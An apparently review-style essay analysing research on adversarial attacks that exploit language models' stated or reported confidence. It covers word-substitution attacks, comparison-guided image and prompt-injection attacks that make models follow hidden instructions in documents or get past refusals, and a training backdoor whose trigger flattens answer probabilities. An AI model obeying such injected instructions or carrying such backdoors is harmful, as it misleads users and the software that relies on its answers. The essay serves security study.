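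CEAttack differs from TextHoaxer and SSPAttack in its search direction as well as its use of the confidence. It starts from the original text and changes as little as it can, while they start from a heavily altered text and work back. The direction may make a difference by itself. Liang and colleagues' PivotAttack also works outwards from the original, but uses only labels. With 100 queries per text on SST-2, it beat TextHoaxer by 54.6% to 50.3% against Google's Gemma 3 and by 52.6% to 42.5% against Qwen2.5. Neither attack uses a stated confidence, so that can't explain the gap. Direction may not explain all of it either, because PivotAttack also chooses its words differently.

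SSPAttack also seems to have stopped almost immediately on most texts, rather than searching and finding nothing. If its successes on SST-2 with Llama took an average of 83.0 queries and its average over all attempts was 11.1, its failures must have averaged only three or four. The same calculation gives three to four queries per failure on the other datasets and with Mistral. By comparison, CEAttack's failures on SST-2 with Llama averaged about 21 queries.

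The similarity limit may be the reason. An attack that starts by changing many words will usually break such a limit and need more queries to get back within it. When Guo and colleagues ran label-only attacks with no such limit against a GPT-4o model, the attacks succeeded on 71.7% of short film reviews within 50 queries. But TextHoaxer had replaced about a third of the words, and its texts had an average similarity of only 0.66. Against BERT, the average similarity of TextHoaxer's texts rose from 0.79 with 50 queries to 0.85 with 150. A rival attack's success rate in a comparison like Formento and colleagues' therefore depends heavily on how many queries it may use and on whether the limit applies throughout the search or only to the final text.

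A fair test would keep CEAttack's search, words, synonyms and number of calls the same and hide only the score. Formento and colleagues' appendix has no such run, but some of its runs provide partial evidence.

In one test, CEAttack could change only a single word, so the model's stated confidence could not help it, as explained earlier. Against Llama, on about 100 texts per dataset, it succeeded 11.8% of the time on SST-2, 9.0% on AG-News and 23.8% on StrategyQA. The SST-2 rate was about the same as SSPAttack's in the main experiment. When CEAttack could change five words and use the confidence to decide how to combine the changes, the rates rose to 20.0%, 17.4% and 52.3%. An attacker without the confidence could also have tried the other four words one at a time, which would have closed some of the gap. The confidence therefore accounts for at most about 8 percentage points on SST-2 and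 AG-News and 28 on StrategyQA, though with samples this small, each figure could be off by several points.

The simpler version of CEAttack asks the model for one guess and a number between 0 and 1, which is closer to what a deployed system would report. Against Llama, it succeeded 16.7% of the time on SST-2, well above SSPAttack's 9.7%. On StrategyQA it succeeded 25.9% of the time, compared with 45.7% for the full CEAttack and 29.7% for SSPAttack. Formento and colleagues suggest that a single number gives a coarser signal. The new prompt also changed the model's answers, raising its accuracy on StrategyQA before any attack from 60% to 65%, so the coarser signal may not be the only reason for the drop.

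The best evidence that the confidence score helps the attacker comes from a run that used it to choose which words to replace. The attacker deleted each word in turn and started with the ones whose deletion changed the score most. Compared with picking words at random, this raised the attack's success rate on SST-2 from 19.7% to 28.3% with Llama and from 17.9% to 23.0% with Mistral, and on AG-News from 38.3% to 49.6% with Mistral. The score must therefore contain information about which words matter. The success rate did not improve on StrategyQA with Llama, probably because the questions are so short that the attack tries most of their words anyway.

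But ranking the words takes extra queries, which an attacker could use in other ways. On about 100 SST-2 texts, letting CEAttack change up to ten random words instead of five raised its success rate to 27.6%, with a similar number of queries. Increasing the number of synonyms to 50 per word brought the rate to 32.6% but nearly tripled the average number of queries per attempt.

CEAttack's lead grew when Formento and colleagues turned up the model's randomness, which they had kept almost off in the main experiment. At a setting common in everyday use, CEAttack succeeded on 35.8% of SST-2 texts with Llama, compared with 5.4% for SSPAttack. On AG-News with Mistral, the rates were 78.4% and 10.8%. Luck probably explains some of the difference. With randomness on, a model can give a wrong answer that has nothing to do with the altered word, and an attack that stops at the first wrong answer counts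 it as a success. CEAttack made two to three times as many queries per attempt as SSPAttack in these two cases, so it had more chances to get such an answer.

### GPT-4o and later models

Formento and colleagues also attacked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The accuracies are all whole percentages, which suggests they used about 100 texts per dataset. They gave CEAttack and SSPAttack 20 synonyms per word. They also ran a larger version of CEAttack that used 50 synonyms per word, ranked words by deletion, and could change up to 20 words on AG-News. The last column shows CEAttack's results against Llama with 20 synonyms.

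| Dataset | SSPAttack on GPT-4o | CEAttack on GPT-4o | Larger CEAttack on GPT-4o | CEAttack on Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 5.3% | 14.6% | 28.4% | 25.9% |
| AG-News | 1.1% | 9.2% | 14.8% | 24.6% |
| StrategyQA | 20.0% | 29.7% | 36.8% | 60.0% |

GPT-4o was clearly harder to fool than Llama. CEAttack again beat SSPAttack, but by only six to nine texts on each dataset. The larger version of CEAttack could overcome much of GPT-4o's resistance, but its successful attacks took 108 queries on SST-2 and 412 on AG-News, where the whole run lasted almost 26 hours.

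The evidence that GPT-4o was better at stating its confidence is less consistent. GPT-4o's ECE was much lower than Llama's on SST-2 (0.029 against 0.126) and AG-News (0.064 against 0.138), but much higher on StrategyQA (0.230 against 0.049). Its AUROC was higher on all three, though by less than 0.002 on SST-2 and AG-News. On StrategyQA it was 0.74 against Llama's 0.66.

Chen and colleagues' study is the closest to a replication. They used the same 20 guesses and five confidence words, but added a second way of editing the text and instructions telling the model to answer carefully. With Llama, their attack succeeded on 33.9% of SST-2 texts and 77.0% of StrategyQA questions. Their figures for CEAttack and its rivals match Formento and colleagues' to the second decimal place, so Chen and colleagues appear to have copied them rather than rerun the attacks. They did not test their own attack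 without the model's stated confidence either, and the second way of editing could account for much of the improvement.

Chen and colleagues also tested the method on two more models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, but did not compare it with other attacks on them. StrategyQA was the easiest target with Llama and Mistral, but it was harder to attack than SST-2 with both new models. With Gemma, the attack succeeded on 12.4% of StrategyQA questions and 42.5% of SST-2 texts. With Qwen, the rates were 23.2% and 37.5%. CEAttack's high success rate on StrategyQA may therefore be due more to Llama and Mistral than to the type of question.

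All these models date from 2024. Later researchers have used stated confidence to guide other kinds of attack, including jailbreaks and altered images (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025, *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*). But nobody appears to have published a rerun of CEAttack's word replacements on the leading models of 2026, or a version of the original experiment that differs only in hiding the score.

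## Do models report confidence precisely enough to guide an attack?

CEAttack built its score from up to 20 guesses per text. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's single stated confidence could not guide an attack when the changes to an image were small. But the same model could compare two versions of an image well enough to guide the search, without stating any confidence.

### Ratings from 1 to 100

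Zhang and colleagues tested confidence ratings on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a downloadable model that takes images as well as text. They ran it themselves, so they could see its logits. They attacked it with Square Attack, an existing method that alters the colours in a randomly placed square of the picture and keeps the change only if it makes the model less sure of the right answer. In this test they used the true logit to decide which changes to keep, so the search was certain to move in the right direction. At each step they also asked the model to rate, from 1 to 100, how confident it was that the picture contained, say, a dog.

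The model almost always answered 0, 5 or 95. An attacker who relied on these ratings would have seen the same number after most changes, whether or not the changes had helped. Zhang and colleagues report the same pattern in commercial models but give no figures. They add that models often refuse to give a rating when the request looks like part of an attack.

How much this matters depends on how far each of the attacker's changes moves the model's confidence. Suppose the model's true probability for "dog" falls from 95% to 5% over 100 changes, by 0.9 percentage points each time. A rating that can only be 95 or 5 will move once in the whole search. Replacing a word can have a far larger effect, as it did in the film review described earlier, and that could change even a crude rating. This may be why the version of CEAttack that prompted the model for a single number still had some success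 on film reviews.

An attacker might get more out of ratings by asking for them in several wordings. Chen and colleagues, who extended CEAttack, put three different instructions to answer carefully in front of the prompt and looked for texts with a low total confidence. They write that the new wordings consistently improved calibration. That is true of the expected calibration error with Llama, which fell for every wording and dataset, on SST-2 from 0.126 to as little as 0.073. With Mistral it rose in five of nine cases. Mistral's AUROC fell in eight of nine, and yet the attack succeeded more often than CEAttack on all three datasets:

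| Dataset (Mistral) | AUROC, original wording | AUROC, three new wordings | CEAttack success | Success with new wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.954 | 0.940, 0.949, 0.928 | 17.9% | 30.2% |
| AG-News | 0.883 | 0.866, 0.865, 0.890 | 38.3% | 54.2% |
| StrategyQA | 0.636 | 0.605, 0.612, 0.536 | 39.3% | 75.7% |

The attack's second way of editing is a likelier explanation for the gains than the combined confidence signal. Adding up three readings could still cancel some of the noise in each, so the total may have been a better signal than any one reading. But the largest gain came on StrategyQA, where one of the new wordings brought the AUROC close to chance. Chen and colleagues also describe their attack as more efficient in queries, but their main results include no query counts, and asking in three wordings takes more calls per text than asking in one.

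### Comparisons instead of ratings

Zhang and colleagues found a better way around the coarse scale. The attacker shows the model the current picture and a slightly changed copy, and asks which is less likely to contain a dog. If the model picks the copy, the attacker makes the next change to that copy. Otherwise, the attacker discards it and tries a different change to the current picture.

A comparison can carry at most one bit of information, while a rating with three possible values could carry up to 1.58 bits. But a rating that stays the same 99 times out of 100 carries only about 0.08 bits. Comparing two pictures directly also avoids rounding each one to a point on a scale, which can hide a small difference.

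Zhang and colleagues checked the answers against the difference between the true logits of the two pictures, again on the 72B Qwen model. When the model preferred the changed copy, it was usually right, and it was wrong only when the two logits were close. It made the opposite mistake more often, rejecting changes that would have helped.

The two kinds of mistake have different costs. Let *p* be the share of random changes that help the attacker, *t* the share of those that the model accepts, and *f* the share of harmful changes that it accepts. If a helpful change gains *g* on average and a harmful one loses *l*, the average progress per comparison is

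$$p\,t\,g - (1-p)\,f\,l.$$

Suppose 20% of changes help, the rest hurt, and gains and losses are equally large. If a model misses half of the helpful changes but never accepts a harmful one, the search takes twice as long but never moves backwards. If it also accepts more than 12.5% of the harmful changes, the search moves backwards on average. Qwen's false positives did little damage because they came where the logits hardly differed, so the loss *l* from each was small.

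A slower search can still fail if the attacker runs out of queries. Zhang and colleagues also observed that commercial models accept changes more readily than Qwen. They could not check whether those extra acceptances were correct because most of these models don't expose logits.

### Results on images

The main image experiment used 57 photographs that every tested model had recognised correctly. The attacker could make up to 1,000 queries per image and change each colour value by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. An attack succeeded if the model then denied that the picture contained the object.

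Zhang and colleagues also tried two other attacks. One used the model's log-probabilities where they were available. The other was a transfer attack, in which they altered images using freely available models and then showed them to the target model without using its feedback.

| Model | Comparisons only | Log-probabilities | Transfer only | Transfer, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 5.3% | 93.0% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
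| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 21.0% | 96.5% | 68.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 47.4% | 82.5% | 75.5% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 26.3% | 45.6% | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 28.1% | 10.5% | 63.2% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 87.7% | 92.9% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.1% | not available | 71.9% | 80.7% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6% | not available | 35.1% | 59.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.0% | not available | 49.1% | 56.1% |
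| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3% | not available | 31.6% | 64.9% |

Comparisons alone fooled every model on some images, but on five of the six models that provided log-probabilities, comparisons were a poor substitute for them. The exception, the larger Llama model, is odd because an exact signal should guide a search at least as well as a noisy version of it. The two attacks probably differed in some other way on that model.

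Comparisons alone also did worse than transfer on every model except Claude Haiku 3.5. They were more useful for continuing a transfer attack. The combination fooled Claude Opus 4 on 37 of the 57 images, compared with 18 for transfer alone. On Qwen 72B and GPT-4o mini, though, it added only one image each.

Zhang and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible, but in one run they print, the target model's explanations of its choices mentioned a purple square and later a large green circle over the fish. A person might well notice these patches, but a colour shift of 32 out of 255 would not hide the fish from them, so the model's final wrong answer was a real error.

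The experiment has no run in which a coin toss replaces the model's answers. Adding coloured squares at random might be enough to fool some models, and the search is close to that when a model accepts most changes. In the printed run, the model accepted four of the first six. The check against Qwen's logits shows that the comparisons contain information, but the success rates don't show how much that information contributed to each attack's success.

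### Hidden instructions in documents

Zhang and colleagues also tested comparisons on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that a model is processing. For example, a model summarising a document might follow a hidden instruction to send an email. Their 56 test cases combined harmless tasks, such as translating or reviewing a CV, with 14 kinds of hidden instruction. The attacker added a string of random tokens after the instruction, replaced part of the string at each step, and asked the target model which version was more likely to trigger the action.

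| Model | Before optimization | Log-probabilities | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.1% | 61.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 32.1% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 76.8% | 75.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28.6% | not available | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26.8% | not available | 62.5% |

On the two GPT-4o models, comparisons and log-probabilities gave results within one test case of each other, so comparisons look much better relative to log-probabilities than they did in the image test. This may be because log-probabilities are a worse guide for attacks that use hidden instructions. In the image test, they measure the answer the attacker wants to change. With hidden instructions, the attacker wants the model to take a particular action with the right details, and a higher probability of a compliant-sounding reply doesn't guarantee that.

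Comparisons also helped Zhang and colleagues get past the safety refusals of most of the models they tried.

### The same search without the comparisons

The rates before optimization don't show how far an attacker could get just by trying many different additions. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) partly tests this. Two of its authors also worked on the earlier paper, and it builds on that paper's comparisons but uses a different model to make them. A small language model writes the text to add after a hidden instruction. A separate model, GPT-4o mini, judges whether each new text is more likely to work than the best one so far, and its preference becomes part of the reward used to train the small model. The attacker only needs to see whether the target carried out the instruction.

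This reward is meant to solve a problem that label-only attackers also face. If every attempt fails, all the attempts score zero and the small model has nothing to learn from, but a comparison can still rank one failed attempt above another.

The researchers then removed the comparisons, the training or both in simulated banking tasks, with up to 260 queries per case. The table shows how often the target obeyed the hidden instruction.

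| Version of the attack | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| Without comparisons | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Without training | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Without either | 90.5% | 17.4% |

Against GPT-4.1 nano, repeated attempts alone, without comparisons or training, succeeded in nine cases out of ten, so we can't learn much about the value of feedback from a high success rate on an easy target. Against the harder GPT-5 nano, comparisons added about 12 percentage points when the small model could learn from them and only two when it couldn't. The gain therefore depended on whether the search could use the comparisons, much as Kaneko and Baldwin found for attackers who ignored the extra information in each reply.

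### Are more capable models easier to attack?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable to their method, and they call this "a concerning security paradox" in the abstract listed for ICLR 2026. The Qwen results fit this conclusion, with success rates of 5.3%, 21.0% and 47.4% from the smallest model to the largest, but most of the other results don't.

The attack fooled the two Llama models on 15 and 16 images. It fooled Claude Haiku 3.5, the cheapest of the three Claude models, on 26 images, Claude Opus 4 on 15 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on eight. It fooled GPT-4o mini on 29 and the later GPT-5 mini on 20. That gap could be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if the claim were true.

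The prompt-injection results are harder to compare because the researchers gave GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 3.5 extra protective instructions to keep them from failing before the attack began. The attack still succeeded more often against GPT-4o mini than against GPT-4o, which had no such instructions. But it succeeded slightly more often against Claude Sonnet 3.7 than against the protected Haiku, a difference of four cases out of 56.

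The Qwen results do support the idea that an attacker can use comparisons only if the model is able to make them. The 3B model kept choosing the first picture even when the researchers swapped the two, so its choices gave the attacker no information. When the attack used log-probabilities instead, it fooled the 3B model on 53 of the 57 images. The 72B model was the easiest of the three to fool with comparisons and the hardest to fool with log-probabilities. Its size seems to have made its comparisons more useful to the attacker while making its answers somewhat harder to change.

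A harder version of the image test, in which the attacker had to make the model identify a particular wrong object, supports the same conclusion. Comparisons never succeeded on any Qwen or Llama model, while log-probabilities sometimes did. Comparisons gave some help on stronger commercial models. The largest gain was on GPT-5 mini, where success rose from 70.1% to 79.0%, a difference of about five images.

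So capability may help an attacker up to the point where a model can compare two inputs reliably. Beyond that, these results give no reason to expect a stronger model to be easier to attack. The results also come from 2024 and 2025 models, and Zhang and colleagues show the check against logits for only one of them. For the others, they infer skill at comparing from how often the attacks succeeded, which also depends on how easily each model is fooled.

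### Models that return probabilities by design

In September 2026 the company TypeSafe introduced Jev, a decision model. Such a model picks from a fixed list of answers and returns a probability for each, so software can act on confident answers and send the rest to a person. OpenAI offers something similar through its Decisions API. An attacker who can read these probabilities has soft-label access, which differs from verbal confidence because the model doesn't write the probabilities out as text. Within weeks, several groups had used them to guide attacks, which gives some idea of how much a more precise signal helps an attacker.

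In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) added a string of words to the end of a document and kept the versions that most raised Jev's probability for the wrong answer. The string was limited to 32 tokens and could not mention the subject of the question. On nine datasets, this turned 58 of 180 confident, correct answers into errors within 2,000 queries. A full search on an email took about two minutes and cost about ten cents. By contrast, ready-made injections changed none of Jev's correct answers in 10,240 tests on emails.

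Half of the 58 successes needed at least 1,380 queries. Jev's probabilities on attacked emails varied by 0.03 to 0.04 when Liu and colleagues repeated the same request, but the search could compensate by checking each apparent success several times. The researchers did not try a label-only search with the same 2,000 queries, so the comparison with ready-made injections shows the combined benefit of searching and reading probabilities.

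The search could also look for a single string that worked on ten documents at once. Strings found this way changed 43% of the answers on 264 documents that weren't used in the search. An attacker who can read the probabilities while preparing such a string doesn't need them when using it.

The kind of change an attacker can make to a prompt seems to matter more than the confidence signal guiding the attack. In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Jev's probabilities to guide twelve kinds of attack on it. Replacing words with synonyms, paraphrasing a sentence or reordering the answer options changed at most 9.1% of correct answers, although the synonym attack could use 256 queries per question. Inserting a flawed argument for a wrong answer changed 77.2% with at most 96 queries. CEAttack, which replaces words, might therefore achieve little against a model like Jev, even if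 it used exact probabilities instead of stated ones.

Hu and colleagues found that a single proposed edit changed the answer in 13.1% of 465 sampled cases, and that searching raised this share to 43.2%. As with Liu's result, part of the increase comes from having more attempts.

Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *JevBreak*, came closest to varying the confidence signal while keeping the model the same. They attacked OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna through the Decisions API, which gives probabilities to two decimal places, and through ordinary chat, where the model returned only a letter. In chat they estimated the probabilities by self-consistency, asking nine times and counting how often the model gave each answer. In both cases the attacker tried to get one particular wrong answer by adding text to the evidence, such as a false claim that somebody had already settled the question.

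| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | Signal | Attack success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions API | Probabilities to two decimals | 88.2% | $0.0067 |
| Chat | Nine votes | 76.5% | $0.0478 |

Nine votes can produce only ten different values, but the attack still succeeded three times in four, at about seven times the price. The true price difference is larger because the chat figure leaves out the cost of the model's output.

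The 12-point gap may not be due to the signal, because the two services also differ in their hidden instructions, how they choose an answer, and whether the model is given the option names that the attacker's text mentions. Birur and colleagues say that isolating the effect of the probabilities would take a label-only search with the same budget, which they did not run.

Precision didn't explain the differences between models either. Four of the seven models tested report probabilities to four decimal places, yet attacks on GPT-6 Luna, which reports two, succeeded more often than attacks on three of those four. Rounding did hinder the attack when the desired answer's reported probability was 0.00, because the attacker couldn't see small increases. The search then tried to lower the leading answer's probability until the desired answer's reported probability rose above 0.00.

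### Does the attacker need a stated confidence?

An attacker doesn't need a numerical confidence rating from the model. Asking the model to compare pictures worked on images where ratings gave the search almost no guidance. The comparison questions asked which picture was less likely to contain a fish, without mentioning confidence. The model mentioned coloured patches over the fish, which suggests that it was judging the pictures rather than examining its own uncertainty.

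So the target doesn't strictly need to be willing to judge its own responses either. An attacker needs some judge that can tell which of two attempts is closer to working, and *Learning to Inject* used a different model for this. The target may still be the better judge, because its answers can reflect weaknesses that another model doesn't share. Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason for asking it directly. But nobody seems to have compared the two judges on the same search, so the size of that advantage is unknown.

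Stated confidence matters more when the attacker can't choose the question. The patient in the earlier example can't show the clinic's model two messages and ask which looks more urgent. But if each reply includes a confidence score, the patient can send the messages separately and compare the scores. Ratings like Qwen's would rarely differ after a small change to the message, but Formento and colleagues got a usable signal from changes as large as replacing a word.

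## Can the stated confidence itself be attacked?

Even when a model's stated confidence is too coarse to guide an attack, it can be worth attacking because people and software act on it. Obadinma and Zhu (NeurIPS 2025) found that small edits to a question could lower a model's stated confidence by about 20 points. On most questions, though, the edits didn't lower it at all, and many answers changed while the confidence stayed the same.

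### What the attacker edits

These attacks are meant to lower the stated confidence without changing the text's meaning. Obadinma and Zhu illustrate this with a question about whether the antiviral drug peramivir is a recommended treatment for Covid-19 in healthy adults. In their example, a casual rewording that misspells the drug's name leaves the answer at "false" but lowers the confidence from 90% to 70%. A model wouldn't necessarily be at fault here, since a misspelt name could belong to a different drug.

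They tried editing three texts: the user's question, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which here tell the model how to report its confidence), and a worked example (a sample question with an answer and a confidence). They usually assume the attacker is someone who tampers with a database that later supplies the question or the worked example, rather than the user, who could simply tell the model to report a different number. In one scenario, a lawyer uses a model to pick out relevant past cases, and an attacker has altered the case files so that the relevant ones get a low confidence.

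The main experiments used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with 200 questions from each of three datasets: StrategyQA, which Formento and colleagues also used; TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions; and MedMCQA, which comes from medical entrance exams. The researchers elicited confidence in four ways. The first used a single prompt, and the second had the model reason step by step before answering. The third, like the multi-step method described earlier, combined the confidences for each step of the reasoning. The fourth averaged the confidence from three runs with the model's randomness switched on.

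### Small edits to the question

Two of the attacks adapt older methods, one of which is TextFooler. They use the model's stated confidence instead of its probabilities to decide which words to change first. One replaces these words with synonyms, and the other also misspells them. Two more attacks pick words at random. One replaces, swaps or deletes them, and the other adds typing errors for up to 25 rounds. All four attacks use the stated confidence to decide which edits to keep.

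The synonym attack lowered the stated confidence on 29% of questions, by an average of 18.5 points on those questions, across all models, datasets and elicitation methods. The average drop over all questions was only about 5 points. The table shows the results for TruthfulQA with a single prompt, the simplest elicitation method.

| Attack | How it picks its targets | Llama: confidence fell | Llama: correct answers changed | GPT-3.5: confidence fell | GPT-3.5: correct answers changed |
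|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | By confidence | 7.0% | 15.9% | 3.5% | 5.6% |
| Synonyms and misspellings | By confidence | 10.5% | 15.9% | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| Random word edits | At random | 19.0% | 57.1% | 9.0% | 21.6% |
| Random typing errors | At random | 25.5% | 73.0% | 13.0% | 33.3% |

The attacks that picked their targets at random changed several times as many answers as those that picked them by confidence. The comparison is imperfect because the random attacks probably damaged the questions more. Deleting a "not", for example, can reverse the correct answer. The limit on changes in meaning was also looser than CEAttack's, with a minimum cosine similarity of 0.80 compared with about 0.88. But if confidence had been a good guide to the important words, we would expect the attacks that used it to do better than this.

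Most of the changed answers also came without any fall in confidence. Counting right and wrong answers together, the random word edits changed 123 of Llama's 200 answers but lowered its confidence on only 38 questions, so at least 85 answers changed without a fall in confidence. The same calculation for GPT-3.5 gives at least 47 of its 65 changed answers.

All the attacks stopped as soon as the answer changed. Any change therefore counted as a success, whether or not the stated confidence had guided the search to it. Stopping then may also have made the drops in confidence smaller than those an attacker who targeted only the confidence could achieve. And because the figures for lowered confidence include questions whose answer changed, they don't show how often an attacker can lower the confidence in an answer that stays correct.

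### What the 100% figure is based on

Obadinma and Zhu report that their attacks changed up to 100% of originally correct answers. One such case is the typing-error attack on Llama when it reasoned step by step on TruthfulQA. In that setting, the four attacks changed 14.3%, 28.6%, 85.7% and 100% of the correct answers, and 11.9%, 10.4%, 87.0% and 97.9% of the wrong ones. With 200 questions, all eight percentages fit only if Llama originally got 7 right and 193 wrong, so the 100% in this case refers to 7 answers.

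The "100%" here therefore means seven answers. Random guessing among four options would have got about 50 right, and GPT-3.5 got about 120 right with the same elicitation method. The most likely explanation is that the researchers' software often misread which option Llama had chosen. If so, some of the recorded changes may also be misreadings. The single-prompt results in the table above are more reliable, because Llama gave 126 correct answers there.

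The study also counts changes to answers that were already wrong. The random word edits changed 69% of Llama's wrong answers with a single prompt, compared with 57% of its correct ones. Some of the changes to wrong answers may have corrected them, so these changes shouldn't count towards an attack success rate.

### Which confidences were easiest to move

The attack's success depended heavily on the elicitation method. On TruthfulQA, the synonym attack lowered Llama's confidence on 3% of questions when the model reasoned step by step, 7% with a single prompt, 23% with averaged replies and 43% with the multi-step method. The multi-step method also produced the lowest average confidence before the attack, 61%, compared with about 87% for the others. Obadinma and Zhu conclude that methods that yield lower confidence are at greater risk.

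Another explanation is that a confidence combined from several numbers has more ways to change. The confidence averaged over replies started at 87%, the same as with the single prompt, but fell on three times as many questions. On StrategyQA, the multi-step confidence started at 84% and still fell on 65% of questions. This fits the results of CEAttack, which also got a finer signal by combining many guesses.

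Some of the drops in average stated confidence were probably due to chance. Replies of 80%, 90% and 90% average 86.7%. If the next three replies to the same question are 80%, 80% and 90%, the average drops to 83.3%. A search that keeps the lowest average will tend to select these chance drops.

The largest falls in confidence are also the strangest. With a single prompt on StrategyQA, Llama's average confidence was only 43%, yet the synonym attack lowered its confidence by an average of 66.5 points on the questions where the attack worked. Some of its confidences must therefore have been high and others close to zero. Llama may sometimes have reported the probability that the answer was "true" instead of the probability that its own answer was correct. A large fall would then just mean that it had switched from "true" to "false".

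Editing the system prompt or the worked example was more effective than editing the question. With the single-prompt and step-by-step methods, the synonym attack lowered confidence in 24% of cases through the system prompt and 27% through the worked example. Through the question, it lowered Llama's confidence in 13% of cases. Editing the system prompt lowered confidence by more (22.5 points, compared with 15.4 for the example), while editing the example changed more answers. Both texts tell the model how to report its confidence, so it makes sense that editing them affects the number it reports, but an outsider can rarely edit them.

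In a smaller test, two of the attacks also lowered the confidence of larger models, Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, in 27% to 47% of cases, though only by 11 to 14 points. None of the models in the study is recent. The newest one listed in *LLM Confidence Deception*, an entry on the study in the security-testing company Promptfoo's catalogue of model weaknesses, is OpenAI's o3, from April 2025.

### Added words that work on many questions

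Obadinma and Zhu also looked for a single string of words that would lower the confidence on any question when added to the system prompt. Their method, ConfidenceTriggers, is a genetic algorithm that starts with random strings drawn from about 2,000 words related to uncertainty. It tests each string on a sample of questions, using all four elicitation methods, and measures how far the average confidence falls. It keeps the best strings unchanged, makes new ones by splicing pairs together and replacing some of their words at random, and repeats the process. In a variant, GPT-4 rephrases the strings so that they read more naturally.

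The search takes many confidence readings, but the attacker only has to do it once. Hypothetically, ten rounds of 20 strings, with each string tested on 20 questions using four elicitation methods, would take 10 × 20 × 20 × 4 = 16,000 readings. The attacker can then reuse the best string indefinitely without seeing the model's stated confidence.

The added words lowered the average confidence by up to 29.5 points, but the effect varied greatly between settings. They also changed answers, mostly because they cluttered the instructions rather than because of which words the search chose. On Llama-3-8B, the optimized words changed 56% of the correct answers, and randomly chosen words changed 45%.

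### Why the confidence often fails to move

Two further tests count against the argument that a stated confidence helps an attacker search. In one, Obadinma and Zhu used film reviews from AdvGLUE, a public collection of texts that other researchers had altered to fool language models, without aiming to change the models' stated confidence. The altered reviews made the models less accurate but lowered their average confidence by at most 5%.

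In the other test, they removed words from the questions. Even with most of the words gone, the average confidence moved by less than 15 points. A person who could read only a few words of a four-option medical exam question would be close to guessing, which means a confidence of about 25%.

The word-removal test is the stronger evidence against the search argument. If removing most of the words barely changes the confidence, removing one will often not change it at all, so an attacker who ranks words by how much deleting each one changes the confidence, as TextFooler does, gets an arbitrary order. The greedy search in the clinic example would also stall if none of the synonyms lowered the confidence.

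The film reviews are weaker evidence on this point because they were finished adversarial examples. An attacker needs the confidence to fall before the answer changes, but afterwards the model may be just as confident in the wrong answer. If a model goes from 90% confident in "positive" to 90% confident in "negative", its average confidence is the same before and after, even if it fell in between. Averages can also hide useful differences between questions. Formento and colleagues got better results when they used their combined score to choose which words to replace, so the signal is not always missing.

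For a user, though, the film reviews are direct evidence. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time with an average confidence of 90%, and an attack cuts its accuracy to 60% but its confidence only to 86%. A system that accepts every answer with a stated confidence above 80% would still accept most of the errors.

A few irrelevant words in the system prompt can substantially lower a model's stated confidence, while removing most of the question hardly changes it. The stated confidence seems to depend on the wrong things, which would explain why it can be both easy to attack and hard to change.

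One reason may be that a model can become less certain of an answer without sounding less certain. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that a single direction in a model's internal representations governs how uncertain its language sounds. A model's position along this direction correlated only moderately with its semantic uncertainty, which is roughly how much the meaning of its answers varies when it answers the same question repeatedly. They studied the wording of answers, so their result may not carry over fully to a percentage that a model gives on request.

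### Defences that didn't protect the confidence

Obadinma and Zhu tried several common defences and found most of them ineffective or counterproductive. One is to have a model paraphrase each incoming text to try to remove the attacker's exact wording. But paraphrasing also rewords the question, which can itself change the model's stated confidence.

Another defence, SmoothLLM, makes several copies of the text, changes random characters in each, and combines the replies. It was designed against jailbreaks, which often depend on an exact string of characters and stop working when a few of them change. But changing a few characters can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Random typing errors were one of the attacks in this study, so the defence may cause some of the same damage.

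Some filters reject text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. According to Promptfoo, the altered texts often had lower perplexity than genuine social media posts, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many ordinary users. A detector built on GPT-4 could recognise explicit requests for a particular confidence, but it missed small edits and optimized words. Using the model's token probabilities instead of its stated confidence might not solve the problem either, because estimates based on them also got worse under attack.

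### A trigger planted in training

Someone who can train a model can change its token probabilities much more. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger made the model give every answer option almost the same probability, but the attack was designed to leave the model's chosen answer unchanged.

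They trained four freely available models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained the trigger. The training minimised a sum of two penalties:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\|\, P) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}$$

Here *P* is the model's set of probabilities for the options when the trigger is present, and *U* gives every option the same probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far *P* is from *U* and is zero when they match. The second penalty keeps the model's answers the same as before, and λ sets the balance between the two penalties.

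The questions had six options. Suppose a model originally gives option A a probability of 95% and each of the others 1%. After training, the trigger might change these to 17.5% and 16.5%. The model still answers A, but the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, rises from 0.40 bits to 2.58, almost the maximum for six options.

Zeng and colleagues used three kinds of trigger: a short inserted string, a slightly reworded prompt, and instructions rewritten in Shakespearean style. The attack with the inserted string succeeded on 100% of test questions for Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and on 97.2% for Yi-34B.

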